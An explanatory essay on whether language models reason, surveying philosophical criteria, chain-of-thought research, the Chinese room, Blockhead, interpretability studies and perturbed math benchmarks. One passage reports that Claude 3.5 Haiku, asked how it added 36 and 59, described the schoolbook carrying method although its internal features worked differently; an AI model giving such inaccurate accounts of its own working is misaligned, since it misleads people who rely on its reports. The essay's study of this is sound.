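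Whether a language model could infer depends heavily on which account is right. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that these networks probably lack the sentence-like representations that the rule-based account needs. They also describe a more permissive account by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who treats inference as a refined kind of association. A machine could meet this standard far more easily. In Buckner's view, a lioness that has learned to attack giraffes only when they are stuck in a sandy riverbed is inferring when she judges that she is seeing such a situation.

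Gottlieb and colleagues use their own test, which is based on how a transition between thoughts can be changed. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it for years, even after learning that poison on the fish caused the vomiting. Reasons don't break this kind of association, but repeated exposure without the bad effect can. Gottlieb and colleagues compare further training on text to such exposure, and training on people's ratings to reward and punishment. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association.

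Conversation is the hard case for them, because a model may stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas once a user tells it that Baltimore is not in Texas. They reply that the model's beliefs would be stored in its adjustable values, which a conversation does not change, so the user's remark cannot become a belief on which the model acts. This is the weakest step in the argument. Elsewhere in the paper they count passing judgements as thoughts, and it is not obvious why only a stored belief could serve as a reason. A person following an argument seems to respond to each point well before committing it to long-term memory.

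### Slow thinking

Psychologists often contrast deliberate thinking with intuition. Boghossian's 2012 paper quotes the best-known version, from Daniel Kahneman. System 1 works automatically and quickly, "with little or no effort and no sense of voluntary control", as when someone notices that one object is farther away than another. System 2 directs attention to effortful mental work, such as checking a complex logical argument. People often associate it with the experience of agency, choice and concentration.

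In this sense only the student reasons, not the expert. The expert may once have worked through such equations slowly, but with practice she has come to perceive the answer, so getting better at algebra has meant reasoning less. Many ordinary inferences fall between the two systems. A man might remember that it rained last night, conclude that the streets are wet and pick his shoes accordingly. This is conscious and voluntary but nearly effortless, and Boghossian calls it "System 1.5".

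The calculator has no attention to give. The reasoning model can use more computation on a problem by writing more steps, which resembles effort from the outside. Whether it counts as effort depends on whether the word requires someone who is trying. Kempt and Lavie liken simulated reasoning to the fast thinking in Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow, because fast thinking draws on experience and habit rather than starting from principles. The same machine can therefore look slow because of its long written working, or fast because of how it arrives at each step.

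### How the word entered machine learning

In machine learning, "reasoning" also came to mean scoring well on a benchmark with that word in its description, and writing intermediate text. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did much to establish both meanings in *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave a language model a few questions with worked solutions, then a new question. With no further training, the model wrote out its own steps before answering. In a version of the paper from April 2022, Google's largest model, PaLM, solved 58.1% of a set of math word problems this way, a record at the time.

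The paper sorted its tasks into arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. One commonsense task was to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and PaLM got 95.4% right, against 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. One symbolic task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Wei and colleagues called the basic version a "toy" task because the examples already supplied the whole method and the model had only to repeat it with new names, as the student does with his formula. They also showed the model only two-word examples and then tested it on names of three and four words. The model did worse than on two-word names but much better than without written steps, so it was doing somewhat more than copying a fixed pattern.

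*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists among its limitations the question of whether the network is actually "reasoning", "which we leave as an open question". Its title makes the claim without that reservation. Wei and Zhou went further in a 2022 post on Google's research blog, titled *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*.

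Højer traces the change through the labels researchers gave their models. GPT-2's developers called it a multitask learner in 2019, and GPT-3's called it a few-shot learner in 2020. After chain-of-thought prompting, researchers began to call such models reasoners. OpenAI's o1, which Kempt and Lavie count as the first reasoning model, followed in 2024. Højer concludes that "reasoning" now describes the format of a model's output. That fits the use of the word for written steps, but a benchmark score depends mostly on whether the answers are right. Some definitions are broader. A survey that Højer quotes includes informal reasoning, which relies on "intuition, experience, and common sense", and so covers much of what psychologists contrast with deliberate thinking.

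Researchers who study the models also disagree about what to treat as reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) finds three candidates in the literature: the visible text, the changing internal states of the network, and the extra computation that a longer answer allows. On some tasks, a model keeps much of the benefit of a chain of thought when meaningless filler replaces the steps, which suggests that extra computation helps by itself. Wang favours the internal states as the default object of study, partly because researchers can sometimes use them to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model writes out the steps. A separate question is whether the model actually used the written steps to reach its answer.

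Højer would replace "reasoning" with "inference", which supposedly carries no psychological associations. But Boghossian uses "inference" for a mental act that no machine performs, and engineers use it for running any trained model, so changing the word would not resolve the disagreement.

### The four cases compared

| Meaning of "reasoning" | Calculator | Student with a formula | Expert who sees the answer | Reasoning model on a new problem |
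|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions follow from premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its steps are valid |
| Solves a new problem in several steps | No | No | No | Yes |
| Takes the premises to support the conclusion | No | Yes | Yes, if tacitly | Not for Boghossian; others disagree about what inference needs |
| Thinks slowly and deliberately | No | Yes | No | Depends on what counts as effort |
| Scores well on a reasoning benchmark | No | Only where the formula applies | Yes | Yes |
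| Writes intermediate text | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The taking condition is the only meaning that can separate both people from both machines. If writing steps counts as effort, defining reasoning as slow thinking or as producing intermediate text gives the same result in all four cases, which may be why people so readily describe reasoning models as slow thinkers.

The expert fails half of these tests, yet nobody would conclude that she can't reason. People would say that she didn't need to this time, and would expect her to work through a harder equation step by step. "Does it reason?" can be about one performance or about an ability, and a single answer, whether quick or laboured, is poor evidence about the ability.

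### Whether developers trade on the ambiguity

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that this range of meanings benefits the people who build and sell AI. Polysemy, where one word has several related senses, is ordinary. They call it strategic when speakers benefit because an audience hears the richer sense, but can still retreat to a narrow technical one. They call this use of technical terms "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight".

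Chain of thought is one of their main examples. They point to the contrast between Wei and colleagues' title and the caveat in the paper. They also point to a setting in some models that turns "thinking" on and produces longer, more elaborate responses. A customer who sees that setting may imagine deliberation, but if someone objects, the developer can say that "thinking" only means extra text.

LaCroix and colleagues think their charge holds if the misunderstanding is foreseeable and companies, universities and the press reward the language that causes it, so they do not accuse every researcher of deceit. The paper is not quite consistent, since it first defines strategic polysemy by the speaker's intention to convey more than one sense and later drops that requirement. Without it, the charge is easier to defend but covers almost any everyday word that a field borrows to its own advantage.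 Their evidence is mostly a collection of terms and headlines, which establishes that the ambiguity exists and is convenient. To show that "reasoning model" also misleads people, someone would have to find out what people think it means.

The complaint dates from the 1970s, when the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. He recommended calling such a part something like G0034 and then seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it understood.

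Sceptics can also exploit the ambiguity. A critic might say that a model does not reason and let readers assume that it can't solve hard problems. If the model then solves one, the critic can reply that the claim was only about whether the model takes its premises to support its conclusions.

### Whether imitating reasoning is reasoning

Kempt and Lavie agree with sceptics that the models lack common sense and any grounding in the world, so their reasoning is brittle and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. But they still think the models reason. People often think a problem through by putting the steps into words, checking them and going back when something fails. A reasoning model imitates this procedure by producing text that it can then work on, which lets it correct itself and solve problems it could not solve in a single step. They conclude that reasoning can be "purely behavioral",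 and that understanding is useful for it but sometimes optional.

One reply is that a simulation is usually not the thing it simulates. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a simulated addition produces a real sum. Reasoning resembles addition if it means reaching conclusions that follow or solving new problems, because a successful imitation of reasoning would then be reasoning. If it means taking premises to support a conclusion, an imitation might reproduce every line of a proof without taking the premises to support anything. Kempt and Lavie's own definition does not fully avoid this difficulty, since a sceptic can deny that a machine trained on human solutions succeeds by its "own intellectual capacity".

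Their comparison with people is more persuasive. Most people, most of the time, do not reason like Aristotle or Newton. Children learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults rely on shortcuts they have never understood. The student with his formula is one of these people, and if he reasons, a model's lack of understanding doesn't by itself show that it can't be reasoning. A defender of the taking condition would say that the student at least believes the formula gives the right answer, and would stop using it if his teacher showed him it didn't. The disagreement is then about whether a model that drops a claim when a user corrects it is doing the same thing, the case Gottlieb and colleagues found hardest.

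### Which shifts are only changes of sense

Some apparent retreats by critics are disagreements between people who meant different things all along, as Simon and Searle did in the case of Deep Blue.

Boghossian published the taking condition in 2012 and ruled out machines in 2018, four years before Wei and colleagues' paper. A philosopher who uses his condition today to deny that a language model reasons may be wrong, but is not adding a new requirement because the model met an old one. Someone who has always used "reasoning" to mean solving new problems, and who began applying the word to language models once they could do so, hasn't changed the criterion either. That person's verdict changed because the machines improved.

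It is different when one person changes the sense of "reasoning" partway through an argument. Suppose a critic says that models cannot reason because they fail at problems with several steps, and later, when they succeed, says that real reasoning requires taking the premises to support the conclusion. The critic has changed the criterion and should give an independent reason for the change. So should a company that reports a higher benchmark score as better reasoning and then advertises a machine that deliberates. Hofstadter, by contrast, seems to have meant much the same by "thought" in 1979 and in 1996. He changed his mind about whether chess required it.

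We can also test a criterion for reasoning by applying it to people. If a model does not reason because it only applies methods it has learned, then neither does a student who does the same. If reasoning requires visible steps, then an expert who reaches an answer without showing any is not reasoning.

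## The argument that pattern matching is not reasoning

Many critics who say that language models don't reason do not base this on a test. They argue from how the models work:

1. A language model works by completing statistical patterns in text.
2. Nothing that works in this way reasons.
3. So a language model does not reason, and its success on a problem is not reasoning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so if both are true, no benchmark score can overturn it. A critic who has always held both premises is not moving the goalposts by dismissing the latest score. But the argument works only if "completing statistical patterns" means the same thing in both premises. If it means producing likely text by any method, the first premise is true of a basic language model, but the second is doubtful. If it means stitching together remembered scraps of text, the second is plausible, but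 the first needs evidence.

### Predicting text, and ways of doing it

The first premise is close to Bender's (2024) account in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, which described language models to a college audience as models of the distribution of text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, agrees that developers train the models to predict text, but denies that this fully describes what the finished system can do. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, a language model connected to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model inside GeneGPT still predicted text, but some of that text was a database query, which the surrounding software ran and returned the result.

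After developers further train a model by reinforcing whatever leads to correct answers, it no longer predicts only what a typical writer would put next.

Even for a basic model, "it predicts the next word" describes a goal without specifying the method. A system could continue the text "17 times 24 equals" by remembering that sentence, by writing some number of about the right length, or by multiplying. All three are ways of predicting text, but only multiplying will keep working for numbers that nobody has multiplied in print. The second premise is about how a system works, so critics need a first premise that specifies which method the model uses.

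### The Chinese room

The best-known support for the second premise is a thought experiment in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

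Searle had in mind a program by Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Searle argued that a computer running such a program has nothing more than he has in the room, so it understands no more than he does.

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that his head would now contain two systems, and that only one of them understands Chinese. Searle found this absurd, because the Chinese system would know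 only that one squiggle follows another. He accused his opponents of assuming what they had to prove, but he did much the same, since the dispute is about whether following such rules could amount to understanding.

Others proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined replacing the cells with water pipes and having the man open and close the valves. He said neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the order in which the cells fire but leaves out whatever it is about them that produces understanding. He called brains machines that think, and allowed that Martians made of different stuff might think too, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough.

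The Chinese room gives less support to the argument about pattern matching than its fame suggests, because Searle's objection applies to every program, including one that applies the rules of a logic textbook perfectly. His conclusion is also about understanding rather than reasoning. The answer about the hamburger does follow from the story, at least as a probable conclusion, so the room reasons in the logical sense. It falls short only under stricter definitions, such as Boghossian's, which requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. The man in the room can't do that, because he doesn't know what the premises are.

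### Blockhead

A year later the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything said to it. He imagined a team of programmers who write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the person answers, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine never says anything foolish, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers now call it Blockhead.

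Nobody could build Block's machine. He roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and allows about 100 sentences in an hour. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

A simpler example makes the same point without an impossible machine. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, and people take him for a genius. But he is repeating each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he found in a comic book. Everyone who learns this stops counting the games as evidence of his intelligence. They haven't changed what they mean by "intelligence", since people have always accepted that a performance can mislead when the intelligence behind it is someone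 else's.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Blockhead's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence. Block concedes that a machine with conversations recorded last year could not discuss this year's news, but an intelligent castaway could not either. Ben-Yami's objection is harder to apply to the chess example, because nothing in Jones's moves gives him away.

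If Block is right, behaviour alone does not settle whether a system reasons, and critics can fairly ask what happens inside a language model. But he argues only that one kind of process rules out intelligence, not that intelligence requires a particular kind. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent because their minds work differently from ours. He also expects that any intelligent machine that gets built will have general methods for learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence will then be its own and not its designers'. So his argument supports the second premise only where "pattern matching" means looking up answers that somebody else worked out, and a critic who uses it against a language model has to show that the model does this.

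### Stochastic parrots

The phrase most people now use for the argument, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. One sentence in the paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper is about other matters, such as the energy that large models use and the prejudices in text from the internet.

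*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds at least seven different claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". One is that a model's apparent competence is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar material, which researchers can test. Another is that a model cannot revise its beliefs, because its adjustable values stay fixed after training. A third is that reasoning means giving reasons to other people and being answerable for them, which no engineering result could refute. The essay argues that critics who lose on one claim can shift to another without saying so. This is possible, but the essay names no one who has done it, and different people would also make different claims if the phrase had always been vague.

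Bender has changed her position little. In her 2026 encyclopedia article, she grants that today's models are more complex than ELIZA but holds that they too are fundamentally "only manipulating linguistic form". She went further in a November 2024 lecture. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that she told students that when a model's output is correct, it is "just by chance", and compared using a model to asking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers.

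Taken literally, Bender's claim is false. In 2022, PaLM solved most of the math word problems it was tested on, and random guessing would have solved almost none, because the answers were numbers. Bender may have meant that nothing in a model aims at truth, so the same process produces both correct and false answers. That is easier to defend for models trained only to imitate text than for reasoning models, whose developers reinforce correct answers. But even the text that the first kind of model imitates contains many true statements.

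In March 2026, Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, published a post titled *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, which the LessWrong essay and its comments quote in part. She still thinks the metaphor fits language models, but says AI systems are not stochastic parrots. She explains that the models "parrot smaller spans of text" according to how probable each is, and are not built for "verbatim playback". She also says the metaphor was meant to expose a logical mistake, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent machine must be intelligent.

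The 2021 sentence was about language models, not a model that runs programs and searches the web, so her title is not necessarily a retreat. Other critics have moved in the same direction. In *On Flocks*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio describes "stepping back" from the parrot metaphor for systems built from several cooperating agents, which he prefers to call "stochastic flocks". Ray and Guest (2026) are firmer in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, saying the issue was always what kind of working the models do, not whether they work. They contrast statistical pattern matching with the repeated, grounded processes that they think constitute thinking. Better performance could not count against a view like theirs, but the view needs an independent argument that thinking has to be grounded in this way.

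### Levels of description

Some critics base the second premise solely on the fact that a model can be described completely in technical terms. If multiplying large tables of numbers accounts for everything a model does, they say, then describing it as reasoning adds nothing. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls this the architectural redundancy argument and quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who called a language model "just a statistical algorithm" that does not think.

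Shevlin answers with a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in his book *Vision*. Marr described an information-processing system at three levels: the task it performs, the procedure it follows, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. When a person senses temperature, the task is to notice whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The procedure compares the signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and the material consists of nerves and parts of the brain. All three descriptions are true at once, and we can also say that the person opened the window because she thought the room was stuffy. Likewise, the fact that a model multiplies numbers doesn't by itself show that it isn't reasoning.

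Bender also writes that distinguishing levels of explanation is helpful, at least in the study of human thought, so both sides accept the distinction. But that distinction doesn't show that any model reasons, since a thunderstorm can also be described at more than one level, and none of those descriptions involves reasoning.

Shevlin allows that facts about the lower levels sometimes rule out a description in mental terms. People with aphantasia report few or no mental images, yet they do well at tasks such as judging whether two drawings show the same object rotated. We say that they do these tasks without mental imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of it, because "mental imagery" refers partly to how a person does a task. Shevlin calls such concepts deep. He suggests that belief and desire are shallow concepts, which depend much less on the underlying machinery.

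The Blockhead thought experiment suggests that reasoning depends at least slightly on the machinery that produces an answer, since looking up somebody else's answer doesn't count. How much it depends on the machinery varies with the meaning of "reasoning", because the taking condition may require more than the logical sense does. Under either meaning, a critic who says "it is only statistics" still has to name the feature of the machinery that rules reasoning out.

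Critics have a better argument, based on where the output comes from. Shevlin argues that a model trained on human writing will produce claims to be happy or sad because people write such things, so these claims are poor evidence that it feels anything. A critic could likewise argue that a model trained on millions of proofs and worked solutions will produce text that looks like reasoning. This is a good reason not to be impressed by how the text looks, but it doesn't explain why the answers are correct, since imitating the style of a proof doesn't make the proof valid.

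### The same argument applied to brains

A nerve cell receives signals from other cells and fires when the total is high enough. No single cell reasons, and at that level the brain contains only these cells and the chemistry that supports them. If a complete description that never mentions thought ruled out reasoning, people wouldn't reason either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a cruder version of this point in 2022 when he wrote "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u".

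Bender replies that comparing the brain to a computer is only the latest in a line of metaphors. Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, and Herbert Spencer compared it to a piano. Her reply works against Altman's claim that people and models do the same thing. But the argument from nerve cells depends only on the fact that mindless parts can make up something that reasons, so it doesn't require the brain to be a computer or even to resemble a language model.

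In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro observes that the man in Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese, but that no single region of the brain understands language either, and calls this a "fatal problem" for the thought experiment. It is fatal to the argument that a whole can't understand because no part does. But Searle has an answer, because he attributed the brain's understanding to its biological powers and held that a program lacks them. He then has to explain which powers matter, and the most he says is that they depend on the brain's chemical and physical structure.

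### What compression rules out

Gilestro also argues that language models can't be lookup tables like Blockhead, because they are orders of magnitude smaller than the text they learned from. The arithmetic supports him. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 70 billion adjustable values, which take up about 140 gigabytes in a common format. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion pieces of text, or around 60 terabytes. The text is about 400 times the size of the model, and no compression method could fit all of it into the model without loss.

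A language model must calculate its probabilities for what comes next, because no table could list them all. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text can receive (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, different passages of a thousand pieces, and it gives probabilities for the next piece after every one. If we treat each whole passage as a state, a model that reads a limited amount of text is a Markov chain, a process in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next. But calling the model "just a Markov chain" doesn't explain how it calculates those probabilities.

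A compressed model can still store a great deal of text. An ordinary novel takes up about half a megabyte, so 140 gigabytes could hold more than a quarter of a million novels if the model stored nothing else. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, found that this same version of Llama had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost completely, although the models they tested had not memorised most books. Lin describes a model's adjustable values as a lossy compression of its training data, and recommends asking whether a particular output repeats the training text exactly or nearly so. A model could have stored the solution to a well-known problem but worked out the solution to a different one.

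Being small does not show that a system reasons either. A table of how often each English word follows every other word is far smaller than the text it summarises, but a program that picks words from it produces nonsense. ELIZA fits into about two hundred lines of code. The compression argument rules out Blockhead but not ELIZA, and Block foresaw a machine between the two. He suggested that a machine meant only to converse as well as most people do could combine a modest number of stored conversations with "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. A serious sceptic today should make a similar claim, that a model has stored many answers and learned a great many shallow rules for adapting them. To check that claim, researchers have to find out what the rules are.

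### Evidence from inside networks

Researchers can read every value in a network, but working out what the values do is hard. One approach is to train a network on a small artificial world whose facts are known. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello, in which a player captures the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. They trained a language model on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The lists contained only the names of squares, with no rules and no description of a board. After training, the move the model rated most likely was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. The researchers then removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model. It still almost never made an illegal move in games with that opening, so it wasn't recalling games.

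To see whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. Because a probe could in principle work out the board from the moves, they also tried one on an untrained network, and it was wrong about 26% of the time.

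The researchers then altered the network's internal activity so that, according to the probe, a particular disc had changed colour. The network's moves changed to fit the altered board, even when that board could never arise in a real game. This matters more than the probe's accuracy because it shows that the network used the information about the board.

The claim that a model only strings together forms that tend to occur together is false for this network, which learned to track the board from text alone. However, Othello is a small domain with exact rules, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot has an equally good model of cooking or law. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 research post, suggests that the network works out the board through many separate rules, each covering a small area. If so, the network tracks the board by matching patterns, and the two descriptions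 are compatible.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of millions of simpler components called features. Each feature tends to become active for something people can recognise, such as Texas or the names of capital cities. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on a given question, then checked the result by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

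Researchers asked a model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. They traced the model's internal features and found that those for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to produce Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step that the model never wrote down, and not only on how often "Dallas" and "Austin" occur near each other. The researchers also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the model was using that association as well.

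The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the sum. The other worked out only the last digit, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 and produce a result ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had evidently learned that explanation from human writing, and the explanation did not describe what the features were doing.

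This evidence poses difficulties for both sides. The last-digit route is close to a lookup table, which supports the sceptic's view. But a table for pairs of single digits has only a hundred entries, and combined with the estimate it handles thousands of sums the model need never have seen. Schoolchildren also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, and we still say they can add. The false explanation shows that a model's account of its own working is unreliable, but people also explain their own behaviour wrongly. Gilestro describes patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half, a patient stood up and began to walk. Asked why, the patient said, "I wanted to get a drink." That reason came from the left half, which controls speech and hadn't seen the word.

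These findings cover only a handful of tasks. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the clearest. The findings are enough to refute the claim that language models never take internal steps towards an answer, but they don't show how often models do this, or whether they do it on problems that people find hard.

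### What "mere pattern matching" must predict

If "pattern matching" means solving a problem by its likeness to earlier examples, a critic has to say what kind of likeness counts. A problem about apples resembles other apple problems on the surface, but it may have the same structure as a problem about trains. Someone who has learned to see that structure has also matched a pattern, and many people would call that reasoning. So the claim that a model *merely* matches patterns must mean that it depends on surface likeness or stored answers.

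In that form the claim makes predictions. A model's accuracy should fall as problems look less like its training text, even when they are no harder. Its answer should often change when names or wording are changed without affecting the logic. It should often give the same answer when one small word reverses the logic, because the problem still looks familiar. Inside the network, researchers should find paths that lead directly from surface cues to the answer, and altering any apparent intermediate step should make little difference. The Othello and Dallas results go against this last prediction, at least for those tasks. Researchers have tested the others by giving models altered versions of familiar problems.

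People make some of the same mistakes, so any such test needs a human comparison. The critic also needs to say beforehand how large a drop in accuracy would count as evidence against reasoning. A prediction that accuracy will fall "somewhat" fits almost any result, including those of a system that reasons but gets distracted.

Bender has made predictions of this kind that don't depend on what anyone thinks a model is made of. One commenter on the LessWrong essay recalls that her 2020 paper with the linguist Alexander Koller said no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". That same year GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Her 2026 article makes a subtler prediction about translating two English sentences into French. In one, the police denied the protestors a permit because they feared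 violence, and in the other, because they advocated violence. A translator has to know who "they" are to choose the right French pronoun. Bender says that surface patterns can approximate this but that the general case requires understanding, so a system with only the patterns should go wrong on enough unusual sentences.

When such a prediction fails, a critic can give up the claim or say that the model must have learned a more abstract pattern. That may well be true. But if every success counts as one more pattern, the claim no longer predicts anything, and by Gilestro's checklist it would count as an argument that no performance could refute. The claim would also apply to a mathematician who sees that a new problem resembles an old one, so the second premise would mean that she doesn't reason either.

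## Experiments that try to separate reasoning from memory

Most experiments that try to separate reasoning from memory change the surface of a problem but not the method of solving it. Researchers take problems that models solve well, change the names, numbers or setting, and compare the scores. A model that has learned the method should do about as well as before. The comparison is fair only if the altered problems are not inherently harder than the originals, and much of the argument over these experiments is about whether they are.

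### One problem, altered by hand

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, includes a problem about a boy picking kiwis. Here it is without its last twist. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? He picks 88 on Sunday, so the total is 190. If he picks *a* on Friday and *b* on Saturday, the answer is always *a* + *b* + 2*a*, or 3*a* + *b*.

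If 44 becomes 31 and 58 becomes 47, the method stays the same and the answer becomes 93 + 47 = 140. A model that had memorised the original problem might still output 190. A model that applied the right method but failed to carry the 1 might output 130. Only 190 suggests recall, but a score that counts correct answers doesn't distinguish the two mistakes.

The next version restores the original numbers and adds that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. They can't have got 185 by recalling the answer to the simpler problem. They seem more likely to have followed a rule of turning every number in a problem into a step of the calculation, which is the sort of shallow rule that a serious sceptic expects to find.

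### Arithmetic in base nine

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tried a more drastic change in a paper called *Reasoning or Reciting?* They took eleven familiar tasks and created "counterfactual" versions by changing a background rule in each, so that the usual answer became wrong. In one, the model had to add two-digit numbers in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a 1 in the second column from the right stands for nine.

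In base nine, 27 + 35 is 63. The last digits, 7 and 5, add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the answer ends in 3 and the 1 is carried. The first digits and the carried 1 then add up to 6. Someone who slipped back into base ten would say 62.

GPT-4, the strongest model Wu and colleagues tested, was nearly perfect at arithmetic in base ten and much worse in base nine, though still far better than chance. They concluded that the models had some general skill at these tasks but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. That conclusion is more careful than the ones either side of the public argument usually draws. Most adults would also be slower and less accurate in base nine, so the drop doesn't by itself set the models apart from people.

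Practice with a number system still seems to affect how well later models add. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on long additions. All three did worse in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, than in base ten with numbers of the same length. Binary addition has fewer rules to learn, so the method's difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference.

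### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to know whether scores on GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems, were reliable. They turned 100 of its questions into templates, like 3*a* + *b* above, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models on these 5,000 questions, showing each model eight worked examples first.

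Scores varied from one set of new versions to another, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the model's range, as would be expected if some of the originals had been in the training data. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added clauses that required more work. They hypothesised that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps seen in training. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, so "genuine" here mostly means not memorised.

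Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, leaving out OpenAI's. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the new versions, but usually by little, and with only 100 original questions a small difference can easily be luck. To allow for this, they fitted an equation for each model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β*v* + *u*ᵢ

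Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *v* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and *u*ᵢ accounts for template *i* being easier or harder than the rest. If β is clearly below zero, the model does worse on new versions than on the originals.

Tested individually, eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop. But 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false alarm. After a standard correction for this, only the drop for Microsoft's small model phi-2 remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 39.7%, and its odds of a correct answer fell to about a quarter of what they had been.

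The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also tried four other ways of presenting the worked examples, two of which had the model write a short program instead of calculating in words. In five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of these formats. For phi-2, it disappeared only when the model could leave the arithmetic to a program, which suggests that phi-2 struggled more with arithmetic than with the method. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models whose drops Długosz and colleagues could explain only by patterns learned in training.

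A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, for example, fell by 6.7 points and just missed the threshold. If each model had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of at least 19 falling would be about 1 in 50,000. The models weren't independent, because they all answered the same hundred questions, but a small general drop is still likely. Larger numbers, contamination, or original questions that happened to be slightly easy could each have caused it.

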